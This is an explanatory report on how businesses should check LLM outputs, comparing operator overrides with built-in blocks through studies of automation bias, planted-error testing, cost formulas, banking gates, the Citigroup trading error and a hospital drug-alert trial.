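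The effect of volume is harder to study in a laboratory. In the experiments described here, no participant had to judge more than 45 cases, which a busy operator might do in a morning. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite evidence that clinicians accept fewer alerts as the alerts repeat, so people may well become less attentive to warnings over long shifts. How much long shifts reduce the detection of wrong prices is unknown.

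People can't learn from errors they never hear about. The heart-sound procedure did not include feedback on whether participants were right. Since customers complain mostly about overcharges, tourism operators could become quite good at spotting those but remain poor at spotting undercharges.

Finally, real errors can be very rare. In a randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%). At that rate, a person who checks 50 cases will see about one error. Schlicker and colleagues note that staying alert is especially hard when a system has made no errors so far. Operators may therefore be more likely to miss an error when the model makes fewer of them.

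### How to measure the detection rate

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. A deployer therefore can't apply a detection rate from dermatology to boat trips and has to measure its own.

The override rate is the easiest figure to collect, but it doesn't measure whether operators notice the errors they are able to correct. The table below shows three invented teams that each handle 1,000 prices and override 30 of them, a rate of 3%.

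| Team | Wrong prices from the system | Wrong prices corrected | Correct prices changed to wrong ones | Wrong prices sent out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 150 | 30 | 0 | 120 |
| C | 30 | 10 | 20 | 40 |

Team A catches every error, team B misses four out of five, and most of team C's overrides do harm. A manager who sees only the 3% override rate can't distinguish the teams. The tourism operators' 5.7% rate of tree switches is just as ambiguous, because it would also be low if they rarely checked.

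*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026), a commentary on the heart-sound study, proposes testing reviewers more directly by putting known errors into their work and counting how many they catch. It also proposes setting thresholds at which the machine must defer. The boat company could take old bookings with settled prices, change the names and dates, and put them back in the queue. It would plant a single mistake in some of them, of a kind the system really makes, such as a misread group size, a wrong branch, the wrong contract or a missing product. It would add no mistakes to the others, to show how often operators change a correct price. Software would have to recognise all these test cases and stop their quotes from reaching a customer.

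The company should count a planted error as corrected only if the operator fixes it properly. An operator who switches the path when the group size is wrong has noticed a problem but has not fixed the error. Recording "noticed" and "corrected" separately shows whether operators need help finding errors or fixing them.

About 90 planted errors are enough to estimate a detection rate of 65% to within ten percentage points. Spread over the tourism enterprise's six months of screenshot orders, they would appear in one order in 43. Planting many more could distort the result, since people look harder when errors are common. Operators should know that the company runs such tests, if only for the sake of trust, though knowing may make them more careful than usual. Neely makes a similar point about the physicians, who knew they were in an experiment. He doubts that a claims assessor who approves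 50 outputs a day would do better.

Planted errors can only be of kinds that somebody has thought of. To find other kinds, another employee prices a random sample of confirmed orders from the original messages, without seeing what the system or the operator decided, and the company investigates every disagreement. If operators had corrected 60 errors in the sample and the second check finds 40 more, the detection rate is 60%. This method takes far more work when errors are rare. At the lung trial's error rate of 2.3%, 1,000 rechecked cases would contain about 23 errors, too few for a useful estimate. At the tourism system's 14.8%, 600 prices would contain about 90 errors. The second employee can also make the same mistake as the operator, particularly when the document needed to decide the case is missing from the file.

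Sebin and Karaman Sebin also recommend that organisations monitor how long operators spend on verification. This measure is crude, but it can show that an operator did not reread the message, for example when they confirm a three-product order in four seconds.

These detection rates may not stay valid for long. A model can change within a month under the same name, as one did in the tests by Simpson and colleagues, and operators may then face fewer or different errors.

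## Which errors should be left to operators, and which should be made impossible?

A company that has measured how many errors its operators miss still has to decide which errors to leave to them. Zhang and colleagues left incomplete orders and wrong selections to operators and ruled out invented prices and incorrect sums by design. Six questions help to make this decision for other systems. Some concern what an operator can do about an error, and others concern what a block (a design that makes the error impossible to produce or carry out) would prevent and what drawbacks it would have.

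### Can the operator see the error before it takes effect?

The misread group size passes this test as long as the screen shows the travel agent's message beside the extracted facts. A wrong number in a published tariff fails because nothing on the price screen reveals the error, so somebody has to check the number before publication.

*RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026) describes a less obvious failure at the Chinese technology company Tencent. A platform there uses LLM agents to help run recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or offers to show each user. On one payment page, staff adjust each item's weight to show it more or less often. One item's actual weight was 67 times lower than the one staff had set, because separate software that limits traffic had changed it. Nobody could have noticed this by reading the settings more carefully. The platform calculated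 the actual weights from daily data and now displays both the set and actual weights.

In another Tencent business, an automatic check before model training found three faults in the input data that staff didn't know about, including a table with no data for one month. Without the check, training would have finished normally on corrupted data. When operators can't see an error in time, designers have to either display what is missing or have software check for it.

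### Does the operator know something the system does not?

Ao and colleagues keep a person in charge of decisions partly because operators sometimes had reasons that nobody had written down, such as an upcoming marketing campaign or a regulatory freeze. An LLM with no record of these can propose a change that fits all the data and is still wrong for the business.

The engineers don't describe any individual case or count how often this happened, and only test users had tried the approval procedure, in 16 runs. The claim therefore rests on the engineers' experience, but it is plausible. For example, a manager at the boat company might have promised an agent last year's price over the phone.

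The sum 42 × 60 fails this test, since the operator has no information about it that the software lacks.

Some of what operators know should be recorded in the system. If a freeze covers every price change until the end of the month, a manager can enter the dates and software can enforce them, which is safer than relying on each operator to remember. But nobody can record every promise and exception in advance, so operators will always know some things that aren't in the system.

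They will also know many things that don't matter. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, work out which questions are worth a person's time. In their set-up, an AI assesses every factor in a case and a person then assesses only a few. Under a linear model, the value of asking the person about one factor is roughly:

value = relevance² × unexplained variation

Unexplained variation is how much people's judgements of that factor vary in ways that the AI's assessment doesn't predict. Relevance is how strongly this variation predicts the outcome. A consistent gap between the person's judgement and the AI's adds no unexplained variation. If an LLM always counted the tour guide as a passenger, every group would be one too large, and software could subtract one. If it recorded "no special agreement" for every order, asking the operator would be very useful, because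 agreements vary and prices depend on them. The operator may also know the colour of the group's bus, but this has no relevance because the price doesn't depend on it.

Tan and colleagues tested the idea on up to 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Human judgements on three of ten aspects, added to the AI's assessments, predicted reviewers' scores almost as well as judgements on all ten. The same three aspects worked for every paper, so a company may need only a short, fixed list of questions for its operators. However, an LLM extracted the judgements from existing reviews instead of the team asking reviewers directly, which probably makes the predictions look better than they would be in practice.

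### Is there a short list of valid alternatives?

The boat tariff has three branches, so an operator who rejects one can choose from two others, both of which lead to real prices. No listed price is right for a private evening cruise that isn't in the catalogue, and letting the operator type one would bring back the invented prices that the design removed. That request should go to somebody who can set a price and publish it.

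A range can limit what operators enter, just as a list can. On Tencent's payment page, staff made about 920 weight changes in 30 days, and each weight had to stay within approved bounds. Staff could use their judgement within those bounds, but a typing slip couldn't take a weight outside them. Some facts need neither a range nor a list. A group size, for example, could be any number, but the operator can copy it from the message.

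### How bad is the harm, and can anyone undo it?

Operators can be left to correct a quote that is 210 yuan too low, because the error costs the boat company little and the company can replace the quote until the agent accepts it. A wrong drug dose should not be left to operators, because the patient may have taken it before anyone rereads the case.

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard for managing hazards in military equipment and software, includes reversibility in its severity scale. Significant environmental damage is "catastrophic" if it is irreversible and one grade lower if it is reversible. A financial loss is catastrophic at $10 million or more and negligible below $100,000. Every pricing error at the boat company would be negligible on this scale, so a business needs its own thresholds.

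An error can also become irreversible before anyone notices it. Once the travel agent has resold the trip to 42 people, the agent can no longer pass on a corrected price. A company that marks its quotes as provisional for a few hours gives its operators more time to make a correction that still works.

### Can designers state the forbidden outcome exactly?

Software can block only the errors its designers can define. For example, it can enforce the rules that a total must equal the quantity times a published price and that no policy applies after its end date. It can't enforce a rule against discounts for groups that don't deserve them without a definition of which groups do.

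A rule can be exact and still block correct answers. Suppose the tourism enterprise blocked every ticket price below 20 yuan as suspicious. One attraction admits guests of certain hotels free, so the rule would block correct quotes for them. Designers can find such problems by running a proposed rule on old cases and counting the correct ones it would have blocked.

Ao and colleagues give a second reason for keeping a person in charge. Some of the LLM's diagnoses made sense by themselves but broke business limits that the agent had no access to. The paper doesn't describe these limits. If someone can state a limit exactly, though, such errors are a better argument for enforcing it in software than for asking a person to watch for violations.

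### How often will operators have to step in?

Tourism operators changed the list of products in 47.9% of orders. Changing the list is a good task for operators despite the workload, because they practise it all day.

An error that occurs once in 5,000 orders fails the test. At 40 orders a day, an operator would meet it about twice a year and would probably not be looking for it. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) discussed how automating an industrial process can expand problems with the human operator instead of eliminating them. She described leaving the operator responsible for abnormal conditions as the "classic" approach, though these are also the conditions people practise least.

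Frequent correction is a bad sign when the system keeps making the same mistake. If the LLM puts every "school party" on the wrong branch and operators move it back 20 times a day, somebody should reword the condition, because operators may miss some of the errors.

### Comparing the costs

Some errors pass enough of these tests that either treatment would work, and the company then has to compare costs. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposes a way to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The method combines the probability of a failure, each one's rates of misses and false alarms, and the costs of wrong decisions and benefits of right ones. The formulas below apply the same idea to overrides and blocks, and each gives an average cost per case.

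Operators correct the errors: p(1 − d)L + (1 − p)fL + r

A block stops the errors: p(1 − b)L + (pb + (1 − p)g)h

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Error rate: share of cases the system gets wrong | 0.15 |
| d | Detection rate: share of errors that operators notice, assuming they then fix them | 0.65 |
| L | Loss from one wrong decision | 50 or 20 |
| f | Share of correct cases that operators change to wrong ones | 0.02 |
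| r | Cost of reviewing one case | 1 |
| b | Share of errors that the block stops | 0.95 |
| g | Share of correct cases that the block stops | 0.03 |
| h | Cost of handling one blocked case | 20 |

The error rate is close to the tourism system's and the detection rate is close to the dermatologists'. The other values are invented.

If the company relies on operators to correct errors, it pays for the errors they miss, the correct decisions they change to wrong ones, and the time they spend checking. If it uses a block instead, it pays for the errors that get through and for manually handling every case the block stops, rightly or wrongly. The costs for 1,000 cases are as follows.

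| Cost | L = 50 | L = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Operators: 52.5 missed errors | 2,625 | 1,050 |
| Operators: 17 harmful overrides | 850 | 340 |
| Operators: 1,000 reviews | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Operators: total** | **4,475** | **2,390** |
| Block: 7.5 errors that get through | 375 | 150 |
| Block: 168 blocked cases to handle | 3,360 | 3,360 |
| **Block: total** | **3,735** | **3,510** |

If each wrong decision costs L, leaving the errors to operators costs 69.5L + 1,000 in total, and blocking them costs 7.5L + 3,360. The totals are equal when L is about 38, so operators are cheaper when a wrong decision costs 20, and the block is cheaper when it costs 50.

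The break-even point changes a lot with the assumptions. It would fall to about 22 if operators caught only 35% of the errors, and to about 11 if handling a blocked case cost 10 instead of 20. Handling makes up 90% of the block's cost at L = 50, so a company that wants to block more errors should first find a cheaper way to handle blocked cases.

Adding operator review to the block can be worse than using the block alone. After the block, 832 cases remain, and only seven or eight contain errors. At the same rates as before, operators reviewing these cases would catch about five errors and spoil about 16 correct cases. At L = 50, the total cost would rise from 3,735 to 5,148.

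The block in this example inspects a finished decision and stops it. If a deterministic engine does the arithmetic instead, no case needs handling afterwards and no correct case gets stopped, so the choice doesn't depend on L.

### What the formula leaves out

An average loss estimated from a small sample can miss rare, very large losses. Suppose most wrong decisions cost 20, but one in 1,000 costs 50,000. The true average is then about 70, well above the break-even point, so the company should use the block. But operators would let through or cause only about 70 wrong decisions in 1,000 cases, and a company that estimated L from those cases would have a 93% chance of seeing none of the 50,000 losses. It would then estimate L at 20 and wrongly reject the block. If a single loss could bankrupt the company or kill someone, minimising the average is the wrong goal even if the estimate is accurate.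 Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss criteria other than expected value.

The formula also doesn't specify whose losses count. If the boat company charges 2,940 yuan instead of 2,520, the travel agent loses 420 yuan and the company gains it. If the company calculated L from its own accounts, it would count this error as a profit. L should therefore include losses to customers, and h should include the cost to a customer who waits while somebody handles a blocked case.

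The formula also treats the rates as fixed, but operators may notice fewer errors as errors become rarer. It assumes that staff handle every blocked case correctly, which biases the comparison towards blocking.

### How safety engineers rank the options

The Department of Defense standard ranks ways of controlling a hazard from most to least effective, rather than starting from a cost comparison. Designers should move down the ranking only when the better options are not feasible or not sufficient. For the boat company, the ranking would look roughly like this.

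1. Eliminate the hazard by design. Software does the arithmetic, so the LLM can't get it wrong.
2. Change the design to make harm less likely or less severe. Quotes stay provisional for a few hours.
3. Add a device that interrupts the accident. Software stops a quote for 42 people priced on the branch for 20 to 39.
4. Add a warning. The screen marks the group size as hard to read.
5. Rely on signs, procedures and training. A manual tells operators to reread every message.

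Relying on operators to find errors unaided is at the bottom of this list. For hazards in the top two grades of severity, the standard advises against using the last option alone. It also doesn't let anyone record a hazard as eliminated because of warnings or training, however good they are. A catastrophic hazard rates at least "medium" until designers eliminate it, even if its probability is below one in a million. The expected-cost formula has no such minimum, so a small enough probability would make any loss look acceptable.

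The ranking predates the 2012 edition. *MIL-STD-882C*, an earlier version, listed design for minimum risk, safety devices, warning devices, and procedures and training. The Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), the current revision, keeps the aim of eliminating hazards where possible and minimising the remaining risks.

The standard treats software separately because engineers can't estimate its probability of failure from historical data as they can for hardware. It grades software by the severity of the possible harm and by how much control it has. Software that acts with no possibility of safe intervention needs the most rigorous analysis and testing. Software whose commands somebody else must complete can get a lighter grade, but the definition also requires redundant, independent safeguards, so an operator's click on "confirm" would not be enough.

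The boat company can at least count errors in thousands of similar orders, which designers of a new weapon can't do.

In failure mode and effects analysis, another engineering method, a team lists the ways a product can fail and rates how severe, how frequent and how hard to detect each failure is, usually from 1 to 10. *Failure mode effect and criticality analysis of ultrasound device by classification tracking* gives a detection score of 1–2 to a failure that is obvious on inspection, 3–4 to one that the operator can judge easily, 5–6 to one that engineers can mostly detect with professional tools, 7–8 to one that needs several methods and tools, and 9–10 to one that known methods can't reliably detect.

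On this scale, a misread group size shown next to the original message might get a 3, and a missing document that nobody has mentioned a 9. Carmakers have used a version that reserves the best score for designs that make it impossible to produce a faulty part, and the second-best for automatic inspection that stops one. That version rates prevention and detection on the same scale, so it suits the choice between a block and an override.

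However, the scores are opinions. *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria*, a guide for teams that do such analyses, tells members to average their scores when they differ slightly and to argue until they agree when they differ more. Neither procedure shows whether operators notice the failure. A company can measure that instead by planting known errors in its queue and counting how many the operators catch.

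### When neither the operator nor the rule can know

Missing proof of eligibility doesn't fit the division between errors operators should correct and errors the system should make impossible. Suppose the boat company charges passengers with a military ID 30 yuan instead of 60, and the agent writes that ten of the 42 passengers are veterans, but nobody has attached any documents. The price is 2,220 yuan if all ten have the ID and 2,520 if none do.

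The operator has a short list of two prices and can choose either with a click, but can't tell which is right, even by rereading the message. Making an operator choose would only record a guess as a human decision. Blocking one of the prices with a fixed rule would also cause errors. "No discount without proof" is exact, but it overcharges veterans who have an ID and weren't told to send it. If the rule were instead to give a discount whenever the agent claims one, some customers who don't qualify would get it. The tourism system's fallback to a price it can verify is a sensible default, as long as somebody tells the customer that a cheaper price exists.

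The system therefore needs a third outcome, asking for evidence. The label that Zhang and colleagues propose for such paths doesn't produce the document, so the system should ask the person who has it. The request should state which document is needed, what the price would be with it, the deadline, and what happens if nothing arrives. For example, the boat company could quote 2,520 yuan now and promise to deduct 30 yuan for each ID that passengers show at the pier.

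A request takes time and annoys customers, so it is worth making only if the answer could change the decision enough to matter. If half of such claims are valid for the whole group, a guess about the ten veterans is wrong by 150 yuan on average, and a short message is clearly worth sending. For one veteran, the average error is 15 yuan, and a refund at the pier may be simpler than delaying the quote.

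The same outcome suits orders that are merely unclear. When staff at Tencent give an ambiguous item name, the platform can prompt them to clarify instead of choosing an item for them. The tourism paper suggests something similar for coordinators who leave products out of their orders.

### When to escalate

Evidence doesn't settle every case. Two valid contracts may give the same agency different prices, or a manager's promise may conflict with the published tariff. The operator then has all the facts but lacks the authority or expertise to decide, so the system should let them escalate the decision to somebody who has both.

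Escalation needs to be a separate option from asking for evidence because different people have to act on each. A request for an ID that goes to a manager will sit there until the manager forwards it to the agent. If a dispute between two contracts goes back to the agent, the agent may pick the cheaper one.

The Tencent platform has a partial version of escalation. When a training job fails, an LLM proposes a repair and reports its confidence. If the confidence is below 0.4, the platform disables the "approve" button, and the operator has to write the new settings. This prevents the operator from quickly approving a doubtful suggestion, but the case stays with the same person. An engineer may well be able to write the settings, but a campaign manager, who in the designers' impression tends to treat the LLM's suggestion as authoritative, may not know what to write and should be able to hand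 the case over. The threshold's usefulness also depends on how accurate the LLM's confidence scores are, and Ao and colleagues have not yet published a test of how accurate its diagnoses are.

Escalating too many cases creates a new queue. If operators escalated all 168 blocked cases in the earlier example, a manager might approve most of them without reading them. Escalating a single question instead of the whole case helps. The manager of the boat company, for example, needs to decide only which contract applies, and software can then work out the price. Tan and colleagues similarly ask a person about a few factors and leave the others to the AI.

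The table below applies the tests to the failures discussed so far. "Block" means preventing an error or stopping it before it takes effect. The next section explains how to build a block and how to lift one that is wrong.

| Failure | Treatment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or an invented price | Block | Software can calculate and copy published prices without error |
| Expired policy, or one for other customers | Block | Software can compare dates and customer codes exactly |
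| Wrong branch where the condition is a number | Block | 42 is not between 20 and 39 |
| Wrong branch where the condition is in prose | Operator: path override | The list of branches is short, but no exact rule covers the wording |
| Misread group size | Operator: input override | The right number is in the message |
| Product missing or changed | Operator: input override, or ask the agent | The agent knows what the group wants |
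| Wrong rule set, and the operator knows which contract applies | Operator: rule-set override | The operator has information that the system lacks |
| Two valid contracts in conflict | Escalate | The operator has the facts but not the authority |
| Wrong number in a published policy | Check before publication; escalate if found later | The price screen shows nothing unusual |
| Reason that nobody wrote down, such as a planned freeze | Operator, then record it | Software can enforce it once somebody has entered it |
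| Missing proof of eligibility | Ask for evidence | Neither the operator nor a rule can know the answer |
| Severe and irreversible harm | Block if designers can define it exactly; otherwise escalate before acting | A correction afterwards comes too late |
| Same mistake many times a day | Fix the cause | Each repetition is another chance to miss it |

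## How are errors blocked by construction, and what happens when the block is wrong?

Designers have five main ways to block an error by construction, so that the system can't produce it or carry it out. The table below shows what each would guarantee at the boat company and what could still go wrong.

| Mechanism | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list: the LLM must choose among approved options | The price comes from one of the tariff's three branches | The LLM picks the wrong branch |
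| Fixed format: software accepts an answer only in a set form | The group size is a whole number | The number is 24 instead of 42 |
| Calculation by software | The total equals the group size times the price | The group size or the price is wrong |
| Checks before a rule's publication | No tariff with a negative price or a missing field takes effect | Somebody copied 60 yuan as 66 |
| Gates: software stops or decides a case by a fixed rule | No group recorded as 42 gets the price for 20 to 39 | The recorded group size is wrong, or the condition is in prose that software can't test |

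Software can enforce a closed list in two ways. An LLM writes its answer in small pieces, so software can stop it from choosing any piece that would lead to an answer outside the list. Or software can let the LLM answer freely and reject any answer that isn't on the list. Both methods also work for a fixed format.

An LLM that chooses from a list should be offered only options that suit the case. *IRIS* (Manna, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that models how crystals change structure and gives LLMs a limited role. When an automatic check fails and no stored rule covers the failure, an LLM picks a repair from a list. In tests on 53 recorded failures, nine models chose correctly in 72–91% of decisions. Nearly all their harmful choices came when the right answer was to stop but the list offered a repair for some other problem.

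The team then had software remove unsuitable repairs before the LLM saw the list, and stop the case if none remained. The success rate rose to 85–97%, and 0.17% of decisions were harmful. Both sets of scores come from the same 53 failures, so the gain may be smaller on new failures.

The boat company could shorten its list in the same way, by removing the branch for 20 to 39 people whenever the recorded group size is 42. But if the LLM has misread 42 as 24, the software will remove the correct branch, and the operator won't be able to pick it until someone fixes the group size.

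A gate before the LLM prevents it from making the decision at all, while a gate after the LLM can check its answer against the facts and reject it.

### Gates in a simulated bank

de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026), in *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, tested both kinds of gate on invented banking cases, such as credit applications and fraud alerts. Each case had an amount, a risk score from 0 to 1, a score from 0 to 1 for how complete the file was, and up to five warning flags. The system had to approve the case, approve it with conditions, escalate it, defer it or decline it, and give its reasons.

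In the text-only version, the LLM received the bank's policy as written instructions and applied them itself. The gated version added eight gates, seven before the LLM and one after it. Software applied the first gate that matched, in this order:

| Condition | Decision |
|---|---|
| Risk above 0.9 and a sanctions flag | Decline |
| Risk above 0.85 and at least three flags | Escalate |
| Amount above $1 million and risk above 0.7 | Escalate |
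| Completeness below 0.15 | Defer |
| Money-laundering flag and risk above 0.7 | Decline |
| Insider flag | Escalate |
| At least two of the money-laundering, sanctions and insider flags, and risk above 0.6 | Decline |
| After the LLM: completeness below 0.3 | Defer, or escalate if risk is above 0.7 |

The order of the rules affects the result. A case with money-laundering and insider flags and a risk of 0.65 fits both the rule that escalates every insider flag and the rule that declines cases with two serious flags. The system escalates it only because the insider rule comes first. Anyone writing gates like these needs to check for overlaps, because each rule can look reasonable by itself.

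The gate after the LLM uses only facts that were available before the LLM ran, and it replaces the LLM's decision regardless of what that decision was. The designers could therefore have put the gate first and avoided running the LLM unnecessarily.

The gated version had other safeguards. For example, software required each of the LLM's arguments to meet a minimum length and use sufficiently varied vocabulary, and escalated the case after two failed retries. The table below shows the results under normal conditions, with 300 cases per version.

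| Measure | Text-only | Gated |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 42.2% | 90.9% |
| Deferrals too vague for a reviewer to act on | 27.3% | 7.4% |
| Decisions that changed when the researchers presented the same facts differently | 33.3% | 26.0% |
| Cases newly deferred or escalated after the researchers made them incomplete | 35.0% | 55.0% |

The gates decided 32.7% of the cases. The big improvement in correct decisions is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers set the right answers using rules that relied on the same risk scores, flags and completeness scores as the gates. The accuracy scores also probably leave out the cases that the researchers classed as ambiguous, about 60% of the total, since neither score corresponds to a whole number of cases out of 300. Gates are bound to do well on clear-cut cases whose answers come from similar rules. The LLM was also an old model,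 Llama 3.1 70B, and a newer one would probably apply the written policy better.

Deferrals improved because of the text the gates write. A gate fills in a template to report, for example, that completeness is 0.112, the minimum is 0.15, and further documents would resolve the case. This is more useful to a reviewer than "further review is needed due to the complexity of the situation", the researchers' example of an empty deferral. But the researchers automatically gave every gate-written deferral a perfect score. Of the deferrals the LLM wrote in the gated version, about 41% were still too vague. The length and vocabulary requirements could not ensure that the reasons contained anything useful.

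The text-only figure of 27.3% also seems to come from very few deferrals, since its margin of uncertainty is consistent with 3 out of 11. The difference from the gated version was not statistically significant under normal conditions.

The researchers then made the files less complete and removed some of the flags. The gated version got only 38.8% of decisions right, against 33.1% for the text-only version, but just 8.8% of its deferrals were vague, compared with 45.3% of the text-only version's. de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González conclude that a bank should measure the quality of the reasons separately from accuracy. This is sensible, but the test may understate the gates' accuracy. The researchers had fixed the right answers before removing the information, so a gate that deferred a newly incomplete case could be marked wrong for a reasonable decision. Removing flags also disables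 any gate that depends on them, so the sanctions gate does nothing if nobody has recorded the sanctions flag.

### Errors that pass every check

Manna and colleagues also tested how well LLMs turn a plain-language request into settings for a calculation. Each of four models handled 50 requests five times. In 9–15 of each model's 250 attempts, the model chose a wrong setting that passed the first gate, because the gate checked only that the settings were complete and consistent.

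Almost all of them came from two requests about the same material. The system stored several profiles for it that used different calculation methods but had identical descriptions, and the models picked the wrong one. After the team rewrote the descriptions to state the differences, each model made at most five such errors. The boat company could reduce wrong choices of rule set the same way, by describing the agency contract as "only for bookings that the contract names" instead of "group rate".

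In another test, the team introduced 53 faults into the system, and the gates caught them all. With the gates off, 14 of the faults silently corrupted the results. However, the faults reproduced failures that the team had already seen. In 23 of the 53 cases, the gates stopped correct data because the team had set a limit too strictly.

In a further test, the team deliberately applied wrong repairs. Seven wrong results passed every check that would run in normal use, because nobody had written the necessary one. Only a comparison with stored answers, which exist only in tests, stopped them. The system had lost part of its data in a failed job and fitted its model to the rest. The team then added a check that refuses incomplete data unless a person authorises their use.

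Missing rules are a larger problem in railway signalling, which has far more rules. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes software that checks track data for the European Train Control System, which supervises train speed and braking. An LLM drafts formal rules from the published standards, people review them, and a deterministic engine applies them to the data.

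Engineers at CLEARSY, a French company, found 147 rules in the standards. They could check 43 of these with the track data they had, and had written 22. The other 125, or 85%, cannot yet block any errors. They publish these numbers so that nobody mistakes a clean result for a complete check. They had also written 60 rules of their own, mostly for internal consistency.

Of 42 rules applied to a dataset with planted errors, 28 passed, seven failed and seven had nothing to check. For example, a rule about the length of loops can't test a track without loops. The software reports such rules separately. If it counted them as passes, the engineers would see 35 passes, including seven for rules that had tested nothing. A pricing screen that displays "all checks passed" can mislead an operator in the same way if some of the checks didn't apply to the order.

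A rule can also be wrong. One rule requires balises, the transponders between the rails that send data to trains, to be at least five metres apart. The software stores distances in hundredths of a metre, so the rule must use 500 for five metres. Some early drafts of distance rules did not account for this unit. A rule that used 5 instead of 500 would accept balises five centimetres apart.

In the engineers' process, a reviewer decides whether the data or the rule is at fault each time a check fails. This can reveal a rule that is too strict, because the reviewer investigates when it blocks good data. A rule that is too lax produces no failed check to review, so a better way to find it is to plant errors that it should catch.

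### Warnings and hard blocks at Citigroup

A hard stop prevents the operator from proceeding, while a soft stop is a warning that the operator can override. Citigroup's London-based trading firm had both in its order system on 2 May 2022, when a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares typed that value into the quantity field. As a result, the system prepared to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

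Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), later fined the firm almost £62 million in total. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a single pop-up contained 711 messages, of which the trader could see only 18 without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) adds that 65 of them were hard blocks and the other 646 were soft warnings. The trader passed all the soft warnings without noticing the mistake.

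Hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the order. A final confirmation then displayed the remaining value, about $196 billion, or nearly 3,400 times the intended sale, and the trader clicked "OK". Later controls blocked or suspended most of the rest, and the trader cancelled the order 14 minutes after placing it. By then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. Several European share indices fell sharply for a few minutes at the same time, and the firm lost $48 million.

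The hard blocks failed to stop the whole order because they applied to its parts. One limited the sale of any single company's shares to $2 billion, but the average sale across the 349 companies was about $1.3 billion. The firm later cut this limit to $250 million, but 349 sales just under the new limit would still add up to $87 billion, so the desk also needed a limit on the total. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013.

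The soft warnings, by contrast, failed because nobody can read 646 warnings before every trade, and the system did not require it. So this case is weak evidence against a single, specific warning, such as one shown to the boat company's operator when a booking is 100 times larger than any other from the same agent. But the trader also accepted the final confirmation, which was a single message showing the total, so a warning is not enough when a mistake can cost millions within minutes.

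### A drug alert that delayed treatment

Hard stops can also prevent the right action. The blood thinner warfarin is much more likely to cause bleeding in patients who also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial of a nearly hard stop on this combination at two hospitals in Philadelphia. The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 doctors and nurse practitioners to the new alert or to the existing practice, in which a pharmacist phoned to warn them.

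The alert blocked the order. Prescribers could get past it by calling the pharmacist or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent a certain type of pneumonia. The researchers wanted prescribers not to reorder the drug within ten minutes, and this happened after 57% of the alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group.

But four patients in the alert group went without treatment they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it preventively. The other two waited for warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The hospital's ethics board, which had initially questioned whether it was ethical to withhold the alert from the control group, ended the trial early.

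Medical records showed no infection or blood clot that these delays could have caused. The researchers had not examined how many patients bled after receiving both drugs, so it is unknown whether the alert did more good than harm overall. Still, four delays is a lot when the alerts in that group concerned only 52 patients.

The trial's measure of success would have hidden the problem, because a prescriber who gave up on a drug counted as a success whether or not the patient needed it. The researchers found the delays because they checked for them every month. A company that counts only how often its block fires, or how often operators obey it, could easily miss the same kind of harm.

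The alert's wording may have contributed. Its instructions were to call the pharmacy if the antibiotic was urgently needed, but to stop the antibiotic before ordering warfarin. They didn't cover a patient who was already taking the antibiotic and needed both drugs.

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing. The exceptions it mentions are the four delays and a rise in infections after an alert meant to shorten antibiotic treatment around heart surgery. But most of these alerts only interrupted the prescriber, so the review is not strong evidence for hard stops. In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, Strom advises hospitals to use hard alerts "extremely judiciously". His example of a justified one is an alert that blocks an order of isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects,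 for a pregnant woman.

### Must a person always be able to override?

In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) argue that systems must always let the user override them, because people remain responsible for the outcome even while the automation is in control. They also recommend that designers interfere with the user's work as little as possible, and they rank a hard stop as the second-strongest form of interference, just below taking control altogether.

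Jalaeian and colleagues warn that automation can't reliably detect when its picture of the world is wrong, and give the example of the Boeing 737 Max. Its software reacted to false sensor readings and kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to regain control. Two crashes killed 346 people. A self-driving car with mud on its sensors may likewise register obstacles on a clear road, and a person has to recognise the mistake.

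They based this design principle on 120 articles and the comments of 21 practitioners, and acknowledge that it still needs testing in practice. It is well informed, but nobody has yet shown that systems that follow it have fewer accidents.

UK regulators, by contrast, want some errors blocked outright. The PRA expects order systems to have all the controls needed to block mistaken manual entries, and it criticised Citigroup for lacking a hard limit on the total. The trader was responsible for the order but still did not notice the mistake. With an unrestricted override, all $444 billion would have gone through, because the trader had already dismissed every warning that could be dismissed.

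The pilots were trying to stop something the machine was doing, whereas the trader was mistakenly trying to make it do something it should not have done. One possible rule is therefore that an operator can always refuse an output but can't force an invalid one through. At the boat company, the operator could refuse to send a quote of 2,940 yuan but could not send one of 2,400 yuan, which no tariff supports.

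This rule works well for both the aircraft and the trading desk. Pilots could switch off a dangerous automatic action. A trader could cancel any order, as the Citigroup trader eventually did, but could not send one above the limit.

The rule works badly for the drug alert. Prescribers could refuse to order the drug, but doing nothing harmed patients who needed the combination that the system treated as invalid. A patient with an infection may not be able to wait three days for an antibiotic, whereas a travel agent can usually wait an hour for a quote. The rule therefore protects people only if refusing is safe, at least for a while, and the definition of "invalid" is right.

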